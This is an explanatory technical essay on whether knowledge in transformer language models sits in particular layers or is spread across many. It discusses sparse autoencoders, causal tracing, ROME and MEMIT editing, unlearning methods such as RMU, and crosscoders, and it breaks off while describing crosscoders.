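# Per-layer and cross-layer representations in language models, and the removal of knowledge spread across layers

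## How knowledge passes through the layers of a transformer

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may be hundreds long in a small model and tens of thousands long in a large one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 in GPT-3 and 43 in the more recent DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each layer adds something to every vector, and the model uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's weights, often billions of numbers, to improve these predictions, and what the model learns about chemistry or French grammar ends up somewhere in those weights.

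Which layers hold a piece of knowledge matters for both interpretability and unlearning. Interpretability research studies what a model represents and how it computes with those representations. Unlearning research tries to remove chosen knowledge or abilities, such as how to make a dangerous pathogen, from a model that has already learned them. Most interpretability tools and many unlearning methods treat one layer at a time. This is convenient and may be right for some knowledge, but there is evidence that some features and abilities span several layers. A tool applied to one layer could miss them, and an edit to one layer could leave much of them intact.

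### The residual stream

Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens: for each token it computes how much weight to give to that token and every earlier one, then copies over a weighted mix of what their vectors contain. The other part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), is a small feed-forward network that works on each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each of the resulting numbers through a nonlinear function $\sigma$, and multiplies by a second matrix:

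$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The numbers in the middle of an MLP are its neurons. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), attention mainly routes and combines information across the text, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts.

Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each token the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own; the layers read from it and write to it by addition. If $h_0$ is the vector at the start and $h_\ell$ the vector after layer $\ell$, a layer does this:

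$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

(The attention part also looks at the vectors of earlier tokens, which this notation hides.) Unrolling the two steps over all the layers so far gives a plain sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\Big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\Big)$$

So the stream after layer 20 is the starting vector plus forty additions. Whatever layer 3 added is still there unless a layer in between has added its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in some MLP neurons whose output weights point nearly opposite to their input weights, which would remove what the neurons read from the stream. Layer 20 can also read layer 3's output directly, without involving the sixteen layers between them. *Talking Heads*, a study of two trained language models, found that earlier layers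 write features into small subspaces of the stream and later layers read them.

The sum leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales each part's input from the stream. For a fixed input, this is little more than division by one number, so the contributions still add up. But that number depends on everything in the stream, and in most modern designs the stream grows with depth. As *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out, each layer's share of the stream shrinks as more layers follow it.

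Some of the newest models have also changed the sum itself. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a residual stream widened into several parallel ones, with the update

$$S_{\text{after}} = M\,S_{\text{before}} + w\,F(r\,S_{\text{before}})$$

Here $S$ holds all the streams and $F$ is one attention or MLP part. The weights $r$ set the mix of streams that $F$ reads, $w$ distributes its output among them, and $M$ mixes the streams with each other. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the four streams of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A typical attention or MLP part used about two of them, and in the second half of the model the streams hardly mixed. Switching off the mixing in layers 22 to 42 raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by 1.9%, while switching it off in layers 0 to 21 raised it by 41%. The state of such a model is still a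 sum of what the layers wrote, but the sum is weighted and the weights vary from token to token. Attention Residuals, a design from the Kimi team, depart further from the plain sum by having each part of the model learn which earlier outputs to read and how much of each (*Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, 2026). Much of the research on features and layers used GPT-2, Pythia or Gemma 2, which all have the plain sum, and how much of it applies to these newer designs is an open question.

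### Features, and the dictionaries that look for them

Researchers usually treat each feature that a layer adds to the stream as a direction. A feature here is a property that the model itself represents, such as "this text is in French". If $\phi$ is the feature's direction, with length 1, and the feature is present at strength $a$, the stream contains $a\phi$, and a later layer can read the strength by taking the dot product $\phi \cdot h$. This approximation works in many cases but fails in some. For example, days of the week seem to lie on a circle in a two-dimensional subspace.

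A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Superposition is the use of overlapping directions to store more features than there are dimensions or neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in tiny networks that had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the directions in each pair pointing opposite ways. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Because the directions overlap, reading along one also picks up a little of its neighbours. This interference is tolerable only because few features are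 present at once. For large language models, superposition is still a hypothesis. Single neurons in them often respond to several unrelated things, as superposition would predict, but Barez and colleagues note that this can also arise in other ways.

If features do overlap like this, looking at neurons one by one won't find them. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first, meaning the vectors it computes along the way. In the notation of Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, it has an encoder and a decoder:

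$$z = \sigma(Uh + b), \qquad \hat{h} = Dz + c$$

The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list $z$, and the decoder tries to rebuild $h$ as $\hat{h}$, a sum of the columns of $D$, each scaled by its entry in $z$. In the classic version, training minimises $\|h-\hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises active entries so that most of $z$ stays at zero. The entries of $z$ are called latents. Each latent is meant to stand for a feature, but one latent can merge two features, or several can split one between them. Shi and colleagues cite a control in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

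A per-layer transcoder (PLT) has the same shape and a different target. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained theirs to take the input $x$ of one MLP and predict that MLP's output:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}x + b_{enc}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

with the loss $\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$. ReLU is the function that sets negative numbers to zero. An SAE describes what is present at some place in the model, while a transcoder describes what one MLP does. The gain is that links between layers become easy to compute. An earlier latent's direct contribution to a later one is its own activation times the dot product of its decoder direction with the later latent's encoder direction. Only the activation depends on the text; the dot product is fixed once training ends.

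A PLT covers one layer because it imitates one MLP. SAEs are restricted to one layer by choice, mostly to save computation. Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders are dictionaries that cover several layers together, but *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton et al., 2024) estimates that a joint dictionary over $L$ layers takes $L$ times the computation of single-layer SAEs with the same total number of latents. A feature's direction can also drift from layer to layer, so one layer's dictionary can't simply be reused at another. Researchers therefore usually train a separate dictionary for each place in the model. Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, has more than 400 of them, covering every layer of the two smaller models at three places per layer.

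### Four meanings of "spread across layers"

*fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas and colleagues, 2026) names three ways for a feature to span layers: it can emerge in stages, persist in the residual stream, or come from several MLPs together. A feature can also be duplicated across layers. People use the same phrase for all four situations, although they are different.

A persistent feature is one that a single layer writes and the running sum carries forward, so it is readable at every later layer. Per-layer SAEs will find it repeatedly, which can look like many copies. Lindsey and colleagues give a hypothetical five-layer example in which two features combine to form a third. Per-layer SAEs would need 13 latents to describe these three features.

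Lindsey and colleagues use the term cross-layer superposition for cases where several layers each add part of a feature, with no intermediate feature between them. Two neighbouring layers that add to the same residual stream can act as "almost parallel branches", in effect one wider layer, where neither depends on the other's output. This may be natural in a model that has more layers than the computation has steps.

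Multi-step computation does depend on the order of the layers. The classic example is the induction head, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose "Barack Obama" has appeared once and "Barack" appears again. An attention head in one layer tags each token with the token before it. A head in a later layer then attends to the token tagged "Barack", which is "Obama", and raises the probability that "Obama" comes next. In the attention-only models that Elhage and colleagues analyzed in 2021, induction heads developed only in those with at least two layers.

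Duplicate copies are the remaining case. Two layers each write the whole feature independently, and either would be enough.

A small example shows how differently these cases behave. Let $\phi$ be the direction for some fact, and suppose layer 12 can use the fact only if it reads $\phi$ at a strength of 0.8 or more. Only layers 5 and 8 help produce $\phi$, and the example ignores interference and normalisation. In the multi-step case, layer 5 writes an intermediate feature $\psi$, and layer 8 writes $\phi$ only if it reads $\psi$. We test each case by ablation, removing a component's contribution and observing what changes. The last column gives the strength that the rest of the model would have to add for layer 12 to use the fact again.

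| Meaning | Layer 5 writes | Layer 8 writes | Layer 12 reads | Layer 5 ablated | Layer 8 ablated | To be restored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persistent | 1.0 | nothing | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 after losing layer 5 |
| Built jointly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 after losing either |
| Multi-step | $\psi$ at 1.0 | 1.0, if it reads $\psi$ | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 after losing either |
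| Duplicate | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | nothing, unless both go |

Ablation correctly identifies layer 5 as the source of a persistent feature. Once layer 5's contribution is removed, the model has to compute the feature again from scratch.

The jointly built feature is more misleading. Ablating layer 5 stops the model from using the fact, but half of the feature still reaches layer 12. A researcher who ablated only layer 5 would wrongly conclude that the fact was stored entirely there. The model would use the fact again if layer 8 wrote 1.6 times as strongly in the direction it already writes, or if layer 12 became slightly more sensitive to that direction.

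In the multi-step case, ablating either layer 5 or layer 8 brings the reading to zero. If layer 5 is ablated, layer 8 can still turn $\psi$ into $\phi$, so the whole feature will return as soon as any layer before it learns to write $\psi$. Ablating layer 8 instead leaves $\psi$ in the stream, and some layer between 8 and 12 would have to learn the conversion to restore the feature.

Duplicates defeat single ablations altogether. Each test comes back negative, and it would be easy to decide that neither layer matters.

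The last column measures a distance, and only experiments can show how many training steps it takes to cover it. Strengthening a direction that a layer already writes should be easier than creating one from nothing. In a real model, normalisation would also make the figures less exact, because removing a contribution shrinks the number that the model divides by.

Just after layer 8, the strength of $\phi$ in the stream is 1.0 in the persistent, joint and multi-step cases, so an SAE applied only there cannot distinguish them. Also reading the stream after layer 5 helps somewhat, because the jointly built feature grows from 0.5 to 1.0 between the two layers. This growth doesn't prove that both layers built the feature, because, as Lindsey and colleagues caution, one layer may produce a feature and a later one merely amplify it, which gives the same two readings. Ablating layer 5 would distinguish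 these possibilities, since the reading after layer 8 would fall to 0 if layer 8 only amplifies the feature and to 0.5 if it helps build it.

Per-layer transcoders model what each MLP adds to the residual stream, but they can miss a feature that several layers each write weakly. This happens because the sparsity penalty shrinks small contributions proportionally more. Suppose an MLP writes a feature at strength $a$, and a latent with a unit-length decoder direction represents it with activation $z$. The loss $(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$ is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 1$, a write of 1.0 gives an activation of 0.5, and a write of 0.5 gives zero. If two layers each write the feature at 0.5, both transcoders would therefore miss it, although an SAE with the same penalty would find it in the summed stream.

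### Suppression and removal

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has some chosen knowledge or ability. The cleanest way is to retrain from scratch without the relevant data, but this is usually far too expensive for a large model, so in practice people edit the weights or fine-tune the model (train it a little further). The difficulty is that a model can stop giving an answer either because the knowledge has been removed from its weights or because it has been suppressed, meaning that the weights still hold the knowledge but the model no longer uses it.

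If an edit makes layer 10 write $-1.0$ along $\phi$ in the persistent-feature example, layer 12 reads zero and the model fails every question about the fact. Layer 5 still writes the feature, though, and undoing the edit restores it to full strength. *Nullify* (2026) describes a method of this general kind for real models. The method takes the difference between the activations when the model is about to give a memorised answer and those when it is about to decline, and adds that difference to the residual stream while the model runs. The weights stay frozen, so any knowledge stored in them remains.

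Suppressing a fact and removing it can lead a model to give the same answers, so telling them apart takes other tests. One is to train a probe, a small classifier, on a layer's activations to find out what information it can read from them. If a probe can still recover the fact after unlearning, the fact is in some sense still there. But probes can read many properties even from networks with random weights, so a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses that information. Shi and colleagues describe work by Gurnee and colleagues (2023) on single neurons that detect French text. Ablating one such neuron raised the prediction loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. The larger model may have had the same information elsewhere, or that neuron may never have had much effect.

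The relearning test examines the weights more directly. After unlearning, researchers fine-tune the model briefly, often on material from the forgotten subject, and measure how quickly the knowledge returns. If much of the feature has survived, as in the jointly built case, it should return quickly. The test can reveal differences that benchmark scores miss. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) found that several methods that had all lowered a model's score to about 40% on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, differed in how fast the knowledge returned.

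Relearning results are hard to interpret without a baseline, because a model can also quickly learn something it never knew. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) gives an example in which small image classifiers had to forget the handwritten digit 3. Several methods reduced accuracy on that digit from 0.988 to zero, and for most of them relearning then restored it to between 0.968 and 0.985. Networks retrained without the digit reached 0.953 on the same test, so only the small gap between these figures is evidence that the methods suppressed the knowledge instead of removing it.

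The question about layers therefore has two parts. The first is what a researcher misses by studying one layer at a time, which in the example was the layer a feature came from or the other half of the feature. The second is what stays in the model after an edit at one layer, and how little further training would bring the ability back. Answering one part does not necessarily answer the other. A researcher who knows exactly which layers write a feature may still only suppress it, while training may remove a feature without the researcher knowing which layers write it, if the training happens to reach every layer that contributes.

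## The view that knowledge sits in particular layers

Studying one layer at a time is safe if the relevant knowledge sits in one layer, or in a short run of layers that a researcher can find. Many people who edit models assume something close to this. Their main evidence comes from causal tracing, a method for finding the layers that matter for a fact, and from successful edits to the layers it identifies.

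Both build on the idea that MLPs hold a model's facts. Geva and colleagues (2021) observed that an MLP can act as a key-value memory. In the formula $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, each row of $W_1$ is a key, a pattern that one neuron compares with the incoming vector. If they match, the neuron becomes active and adds its column of $W_2$, the value, to the residual stream. For example, a neuron might respond to the Space Needle and push the stream towards "Seattle". Dai and colleagues (2022) looked for such neurons in BERT, an older language model, and called them knowledge neurons. Altering a small set of them could change the model's answers about a fact. Each neuron belongs to one layer, so a fact that depends on a few neurons depends on at most a few layers, though these may not be adjacent.

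### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find out where a model recalls a fact. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. Run the model normally and save all its activations. It should predict "Seattle".
2. Add random noise to the starting vectors of the words "Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability of "Seattle" falls.
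3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one token and one layer put the saved vector back. Let the rest of the model carry on from there.

The indirect effect of that vector is how far the answer recovers:

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring vectors right before the answer also had a large effect, as expected, but the effect in the middle layers was a new finding. It came mostly from MLPs. Restoring MLP outputs at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs.

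The vector restored at layer 15 is the running sum of everything up to that point, so a large effect there doesn't mean that layer 15 wrote the fact. Meng and colleagues therefore added a test in which they restored a vector as before, but froze the later MLPs at that token to their outputs from the noisy run. Vectors in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention parts made no comparable difference. So the middle MLPs have to process the clean subject name before the answer becomes available.

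Meng and colleagues concluded that each middle-layer MLP responds to the subject by adding some of the subject's properties to the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers copies the accumulated sum to the last token. They also conjectured that any of the middle-layer MLPs could store any fact equally well. This claim is weaker than the one people often attribute to them, because it only places facts within a range of layers.

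Tracing can miss features that several layers build jointly. In the earlier example, layers 5 and 8 each write half of a feature, and layer 12 needs a strength of 0.8. Restoring the stream after layer 8 brings back the full 1.0. Restoring only layer 5's output, or only layer 8's, gives 0.5, so the model still fails and both layers would look irrelevant.

### Editing one layer, then six

If a middle MLP can store any fact, we should be able to write a new one into it. ROME (rank-one model editing), from the same paper, does this by changing only the second matrix, $W$, of one MLP. It treats the input to $W$, the list of neuron activations, as the key $k$ and the output $Wk$ as the value.

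To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first needs the key $k_*$ for "Space Needle". It averages the neuron activations at the name's last token over a set of short random texts that end with the name. It then uses gradient descent to find a value $v_*$ that makes the model predict "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A penalty discourages changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the tower stays a tower. The edit itself is a formula:

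$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and gives $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output shifts by $\Lambda\,(k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k)$, which is small when $k$ has little in common with $k_*$. The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, and using its inverse reduces the change along directions that are common in ordinary text. The change is called "rank one" because it is a column vector times a row vector.

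In a test on 10,000 question-answering records with GPT-2 XL, ROME raised accuracy on the edited statements from 22.2% to 99.8%. Fine-tuning one layer reached 99.6%, but only 47.2% on paraphrases, so the model had mostly learned the wording. On a harder set of false statements, ROME's edits carried over to paraphrases without changing neighbouring facts, while the competing methods achieved only one of the two.

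So one layer can hold a fact in a form that the rest of the model can use, but this doesn't show that the old fact was stored in that layer. ROME searches for $v_*$ with every other layer running, so if other layers also push towards "Seattle", the search finds a value strong enough to outweigh them. Those other layers are left unchanged, which is acceptable when correcting a fact but not when removing dangerous knowledge. The layer with the strongest trace also may not be the best one to edit, a question that *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested directly.

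Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the approach to thousands of facts with a method called MEMIT. They repeated the freezing test on GPT-J, a 28-layer model, and found that the MLPs mattered up to about layer 8. MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, whereas ROME by default edits only layer 6.

For each new fact, MEMIT finds the vector $z$ that the stream should contain after layer 8. The gap between $z$ and the current vector $h_8$ is what the six layers have to supply between them. Working upwards from layer 3, the method asks layer $\ell$ to add

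$$r_\ell = \frac{z - h_8}{8 - \ell + 1}$$

Layer 3 gets a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and layer 8 the whole remainder. The method recomputes the keys and the gap after each edit because, as *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) explains, changing one MLP alters what every higher MLP reads. Within a layer, all the new facts go in together:

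$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

Here the columns of $K_1$ are the new keys, the columns of $R$ are the additions they should produce, and $C_0$ stands for the associations already in the layer. A larger $C_0$ preserves the old facts better but makes the new ones less accurate.

After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT gave the right answer for 96.7% of the edited facts. ROME managed 21.0%, which is worse than the unedited model's 26.4%. On unrelated facts, ROME's accuracy was 0.9%, against 26.6% for MEMIT and 27.0% with no edits. ROME edits one layer and MEMIT edits several, but ROME also had to insert its facts one after another while MEMIT inserted them as a batch, so the number of layers may not be the only reason for the gap. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) made repeated edits with both methods. Both damaged the model gradually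 and then severely and suddenly, but the gradual phase lasted much longer with MEMIT. The paper conjectures that a fact is stored in several layers and that forcing the whole change into one of them makes the model unstable. This is plausible, though smaller changes per layer might help even if each fact were stored in a single layer.

Meng and colleagues accept in the MEMIT paper that editing one layer is not enough for thousands of edits. They write that a range of MLPs plays a "joint mediating role" in recall, which is hard to reconcile with a fact being stored in just one of them. Their stated reason for spreading the edit is more practical: smaller weight changes make edits more robust. MEMIT still changes only 6 of GPT-J's 28 layers, which fits a weaker claim that knowledge sits in a band of layers. Recent work on unlearning also uses the idea in this form.

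### Choosing layers for unlearning

The best-known unlearning method that works on a few layers is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), from 2024. It picks a layer and trains the model to produce noise there whenever the text is about the forbidden subject. In a simplified form, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\|a(x) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\|a(x) - a_0(x)\|^2$$

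where $a(x)$ is the activation at the chosen layer, $a_0(x)$ is the original model's activation on the same text, $u$ is a fixed random vector and $c$ sets its size. The second term keeps activations on harmless text where they were. Training changes weights in only three consecutive layers, usually in the early or middle part of the model. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, tried layers 3, 7 and 11 of the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B.

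RMU greatly lowered the number of correct answers the older Gemma 2B gave on the biology part of WMDP, and barely affected its answers to unrelated questions. The model also began to answer "A" to 62% of the questions, up from 25%. This is how a model behaves when it can't process the question, and it may or may not have lost the knowledge. Whether the effect survives relearning is a separate question.

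RMU's original version found its layers by trial and error. Three methods from 2026 try to choose them on principle.

*KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses causal tracing to choose which layers to train. It traces each model once, on the same 1,000 statements as the ROME work, and takes the ten layers whose MLPs have the largest effect. It then searches from the middle of that list towards deeper layers for four neighbouring layers, most of which are on the list. It trains the second MLP matrix in each of the four to push activations on forbidden text away from their original direction, and filters out most of any weight change that would affect the layers' response to ordinary text.

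In the layer comparison, the procedure selected layers 6 to 9. Editing layers 12 to 15, or 21 to 24, failed to remove the knowledge, which is consistent with the view that knowledge sits in particular layers. But the highest causal scores were in layers 3 to 6, and editing those also failed to remove the knowledge and severely damaged general ability. Layers 10 to 12 can also score highly, and editing them was harmful too. Fang and colleagues suggest that the earliest layers process generic features and that the later ones handle the transition to attention. That may be right, but it would mean that causal tracing finds only the approximate region, and a rule based on failed edits determines the specific layers.

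Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem in *ZeroUnlearn*, which adapts ROME-style editing to unlearning. The method redirects the key for a sensitive fact to a neutral output, such as the end of the text, and multiplies the MLP's second matrix by a projection that removes the old output's direction. The edited MLP can then no longer write in that direction for any input, but other layers still can. In a test with 1,000 facts to forget, a variant for larger batches cut the average probability of the original answers in Llama 3.2 from 22.1% to zero, while MEMIT cut it to 13.8%. Accuracy on neighbouring facts also fell, from 20.6% to 12.4%.

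In tracing on the Llama models, the effect for the subject's last token peaked in the bottom layers. Editing there significantly harmed general ability, so Lin and colleagues instead edited the middle layers, where the effect for the prompt's last token peaked. This seems a reasonable engineering decision, but it is awkward as evidence about where facts sit, because the ROME work had tied recall to the subject's last token.

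Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026), in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, look for layers where the same content in different languages produces similar activations, rather than measuring causal effects. They expect an edit to those layers to carry over to languages not used in the unlearning. In Llama 3.1 8B, they identified layers 8 to 23. They first fine-tuned the model on school subjects in seven languages, then used a one-layer version of RMU to remove chemistry, training only on English, Spanish and Portuguese. The table gives accuracy in percent. The averages cover all seven languages, and German is one of the four left out of the unlearning.

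| Layer edited | Chemistry (to forget) | History and law (to keep) | History and law, German |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74.9 | 59.1 | 58 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 21.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 44.6 | 35 |
| 9 | 1.3 | 54.7 | 49 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 57.3 | 56 |
| 30 | 74.0 | 59.1 | 58 |

The right layer seems to depend a good deal on the unlearning method, so Li and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of layer determines whether multilingual unlearning succeeds looks too strong. With SimNPO, which trains the model's output to avoid the unwanted answers, editing a shallow layer brought chemistry down to 0.7% and kept history and law at 55.3%, nearly as good as the 58.6% from layer 9. With SLUG, which takes a single large gradient step, editing layer 9 erased both subject areas completely. On Qwen 2.5 7B, editing the recommended layer still left chemistry at 15.8%, though editing deeper left it at 33.7%.

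The questions have four options, so a model that had merely forgotten its chemistry could still get about a quarter right by guessing. Scores of 0 to 2% suggest that the model no longer gives usable answers to such questions. Li and colleagues also decoded the activations of intermediate layers into answers and found the chemistry almost gone. But RMU at layer 9 corrupts the input to every later layer, so the knowledge would seem to be missing from those layers whether the edit had removed it or only blocked it.

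All three methods work better on some layers than on others, which supports choosing layers carefully but is weaker evidence that knowledge sits in those layers. Damage to an early layer disrupts everything after it, and by a late layer the answer may already be on its way to the output. The best place to interrupt recall would then be in between, even if every layer held a little of the knowledge.

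### The practical case

Even someone who doubts that knowledge is local has good reasons to work on few layers, such as needing less computation. Single-layer dictionaries take far less computation than joint ones, and a researcher who cares about one layer can train a dictionary for that layer only. Editing few layers also takes less time. In the KUDA experiments, ten passes of RMU over the WMDP data took 55 minutes on Zephyr 7B, while gradient ascent on all the weights, which trains the model to get the forbidden text wrong, took over four hours.

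Collateral damage is a stronger reason. Zephyr started with 63.8% on WMDP biology and 58.1% on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. Fang and colleagues report these scores after unlearning:

| Method | Weights changed | WMDP biology | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient ascent | All | 27.1 | 33.0 |
| NPO | All | 42.9 | 45.7 |
| SimNPO | All | 39.6 | 48.3 |
| RMU | A few layers | 29.2 | 56.9 |
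| KUDA | Four layers | 29.9 | 57.1 |

The methods differ in their losses as well as in how much of the model they change, so the table can't show how much of the benefit comes from leaving most layers alone. In a more controlled comparison, KUDA used the same loss and the same four layers but also trained one of the attention matrices in each. Zephyr's MMLU score then dropped to 33.1% and its biology score rose to 41.4%, so in this case changing more of the model did more harm to general ability and removed less of the target knowledge. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) agrees that localised edits are more stable and precise, but adds that they rely on a clean separation between the target and everything else, which holds only approximately in large models.

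Single-layer dictionaries also find features that make sense. Farrell and colleagues describe a latent at layer 9 of Gemma 2B, which has 18 layers, that responds to text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. On a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, setting the latent to about −20 whenever it was active flipped the model from over 99% confidence in the correct option to over 99% confidence in a wrong one, without hurting performance on unrelated questions. Doing the same to randomly chosen latents had either no effect or large side effects.

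Setting the same latent to zero, however, had no noticeable effect. If this latent had been the model's only source for the answer, zeroing it should have been enough. Either the model also had the information in another form, at that layer or elsewhere, or it never used this latent and the negative value worked by pushing the residual stream into an unusual state. A feature can be easy to find at one layer and useful for steering the model without being where the model stores the knowledge.

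### What the view predicts

If knowledge sits in a band of layers, such as layers 6 to 9, the other layers should hold too little to rebuild it. After an edit to the band removes the knowledge, brief fine-tuning of the whole model should restore it no faster than it would teach the same material to a model that never had it. Widening the edit to layers 3 to 20 should add damage without making the removal last longer. Tracing should predict which edits work, without a second rule to exclude high-scoring layers where edits fail. For interpretability, a dictionary trained on many layers together should find few important features that dictionaries trained on single layers miss. It would count heavily against the view if the knowledge returned quickly after a careful edit to the band, or if editing layers that tracing had ranked low made the removal clearly more durable.

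## The view that features belong to many layers at once

Training adjusts all the layers of a model at once to improve its final prediction, so a feature can be split between, say, layer 5 and layer 8 if that helps. Researchers at Anthropic have made the fullest case that models do this. Lindsey and colleagues set out the argument in October 2024, along with the crosscoder, a dictionary meant to find such features. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues used a related tool, the cross-layer transcoder, to follow a model's computation from one feature to the next.

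### Why layers might share a step

Take two neighbouring layers, A and B, and leave out attention and normalisation. Layer A's MLP reads the stream $h$ and adds $M_A(h)$. Layer B's MLP reads the result, so together they add

$$M_A(h) + M_B\big(h + M_A(h)\big)$$

Layer B responds to layer A's output only if B's keys overlap with it. In a stream with thousands of dimensions, there is plenty of room for them to be nearly at right angles. The second term is then close to $M_B(h)$, and the sum becomes

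$$M_A(h)+M_B(h) = \begin{bmatrix} W_2^A & W_2^B\end{bmatrix}\,\sigma\!\left(\begin{bmatrix}W_1^A\\ W_1^B\end{bmatrix}h+\begin{bmatrix}b_1^A\\ b_1^B\end{bmatrix}\right)+b_2^A+b_2^B$$

This is the formula for a single MLP with the neurons of both A and B, which is why Lindsey and colleagues call the layers "almost parallel branches". They are not fully parallel because B can still receive A's output, and the model may use that connection for some features but not others.

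Under superposition, a feature usually corresponds to a combination of several neurons. If two MLPs act as one wide MLP, a feature's neurons could be split between them. Many questions may take only five or six sequential steps, far fewer than the layers in a 48-layer model. Splitting a step between layers would let the model use more neurons for that step than any one layer has. Some image models have branches that actually run in parallel, and researchers already train one dictionary on all of those branches together.

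The argument makes cross-layer superposition plausible but doesn't show how common it is. Theory doesn't help much yet either. Shi and colleagues looked for a published bound on how many features several layers could store jointly and found none.

### Thirteen latents for three features

In the five-layer example, per-layer SAEs need 13 latents for three features because they use a separate latent for a feature at each layer where it appears. Features 1 and 2 are in the residual stream at all five layers, from $L$ to $L+4$, so they take five latents each. The MLPs in layers $L+2$ and $L+3$ combine them into feature 3, perhaps writing it only when both are present. Feature 3 is therefore in the stream at the last three layers and takes three latents.

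The problem is even worse in a causal diagram, which needs ten arrows from latents to their copies in the next layer, and four more for the two layers where features 1 and 2 produce feature 3. The first ten show only that a feature is still present. An ideal dictionary for all five layers would have three latents, and its diagram would need only two arrows, from features 1 and 2 to feature 3.

The example mixes two of the meanings of "spread across layers". Features 1 and 2 persist across layers, while two layers build feature 3 together. A joint dictionary shortens the description in both cases, so we can't distinguish them from the shorter description alone.

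### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder is an SAE with one list of latents for many layers. Each layer $\ell$ has its own encoder matrix $U_\ell$ and decoder matrix $D_\ell$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell U_\ell h_\ell + b\Big), \qquad \hat{h}_\ell = D_\ell z + c_\ell$$

The encoder sums the contributions from all the layers before applying the ReLU, so weak signs of a feature at several layers can together activate a latent. Column $i$ of $D_\ell$, written $d_{\ell,i}$, is the direction of latent $i$ at layer $\ell$, and its length measures how strongly the latent appears there. A crosscoder treats a feature as the same across layers if it is active on the same pieces of text, even if its direction changes. Yun and colleagues had earlier fitted one dictionary to all the layers of a model, which treats a feature as the same only while it keeps the same direction.

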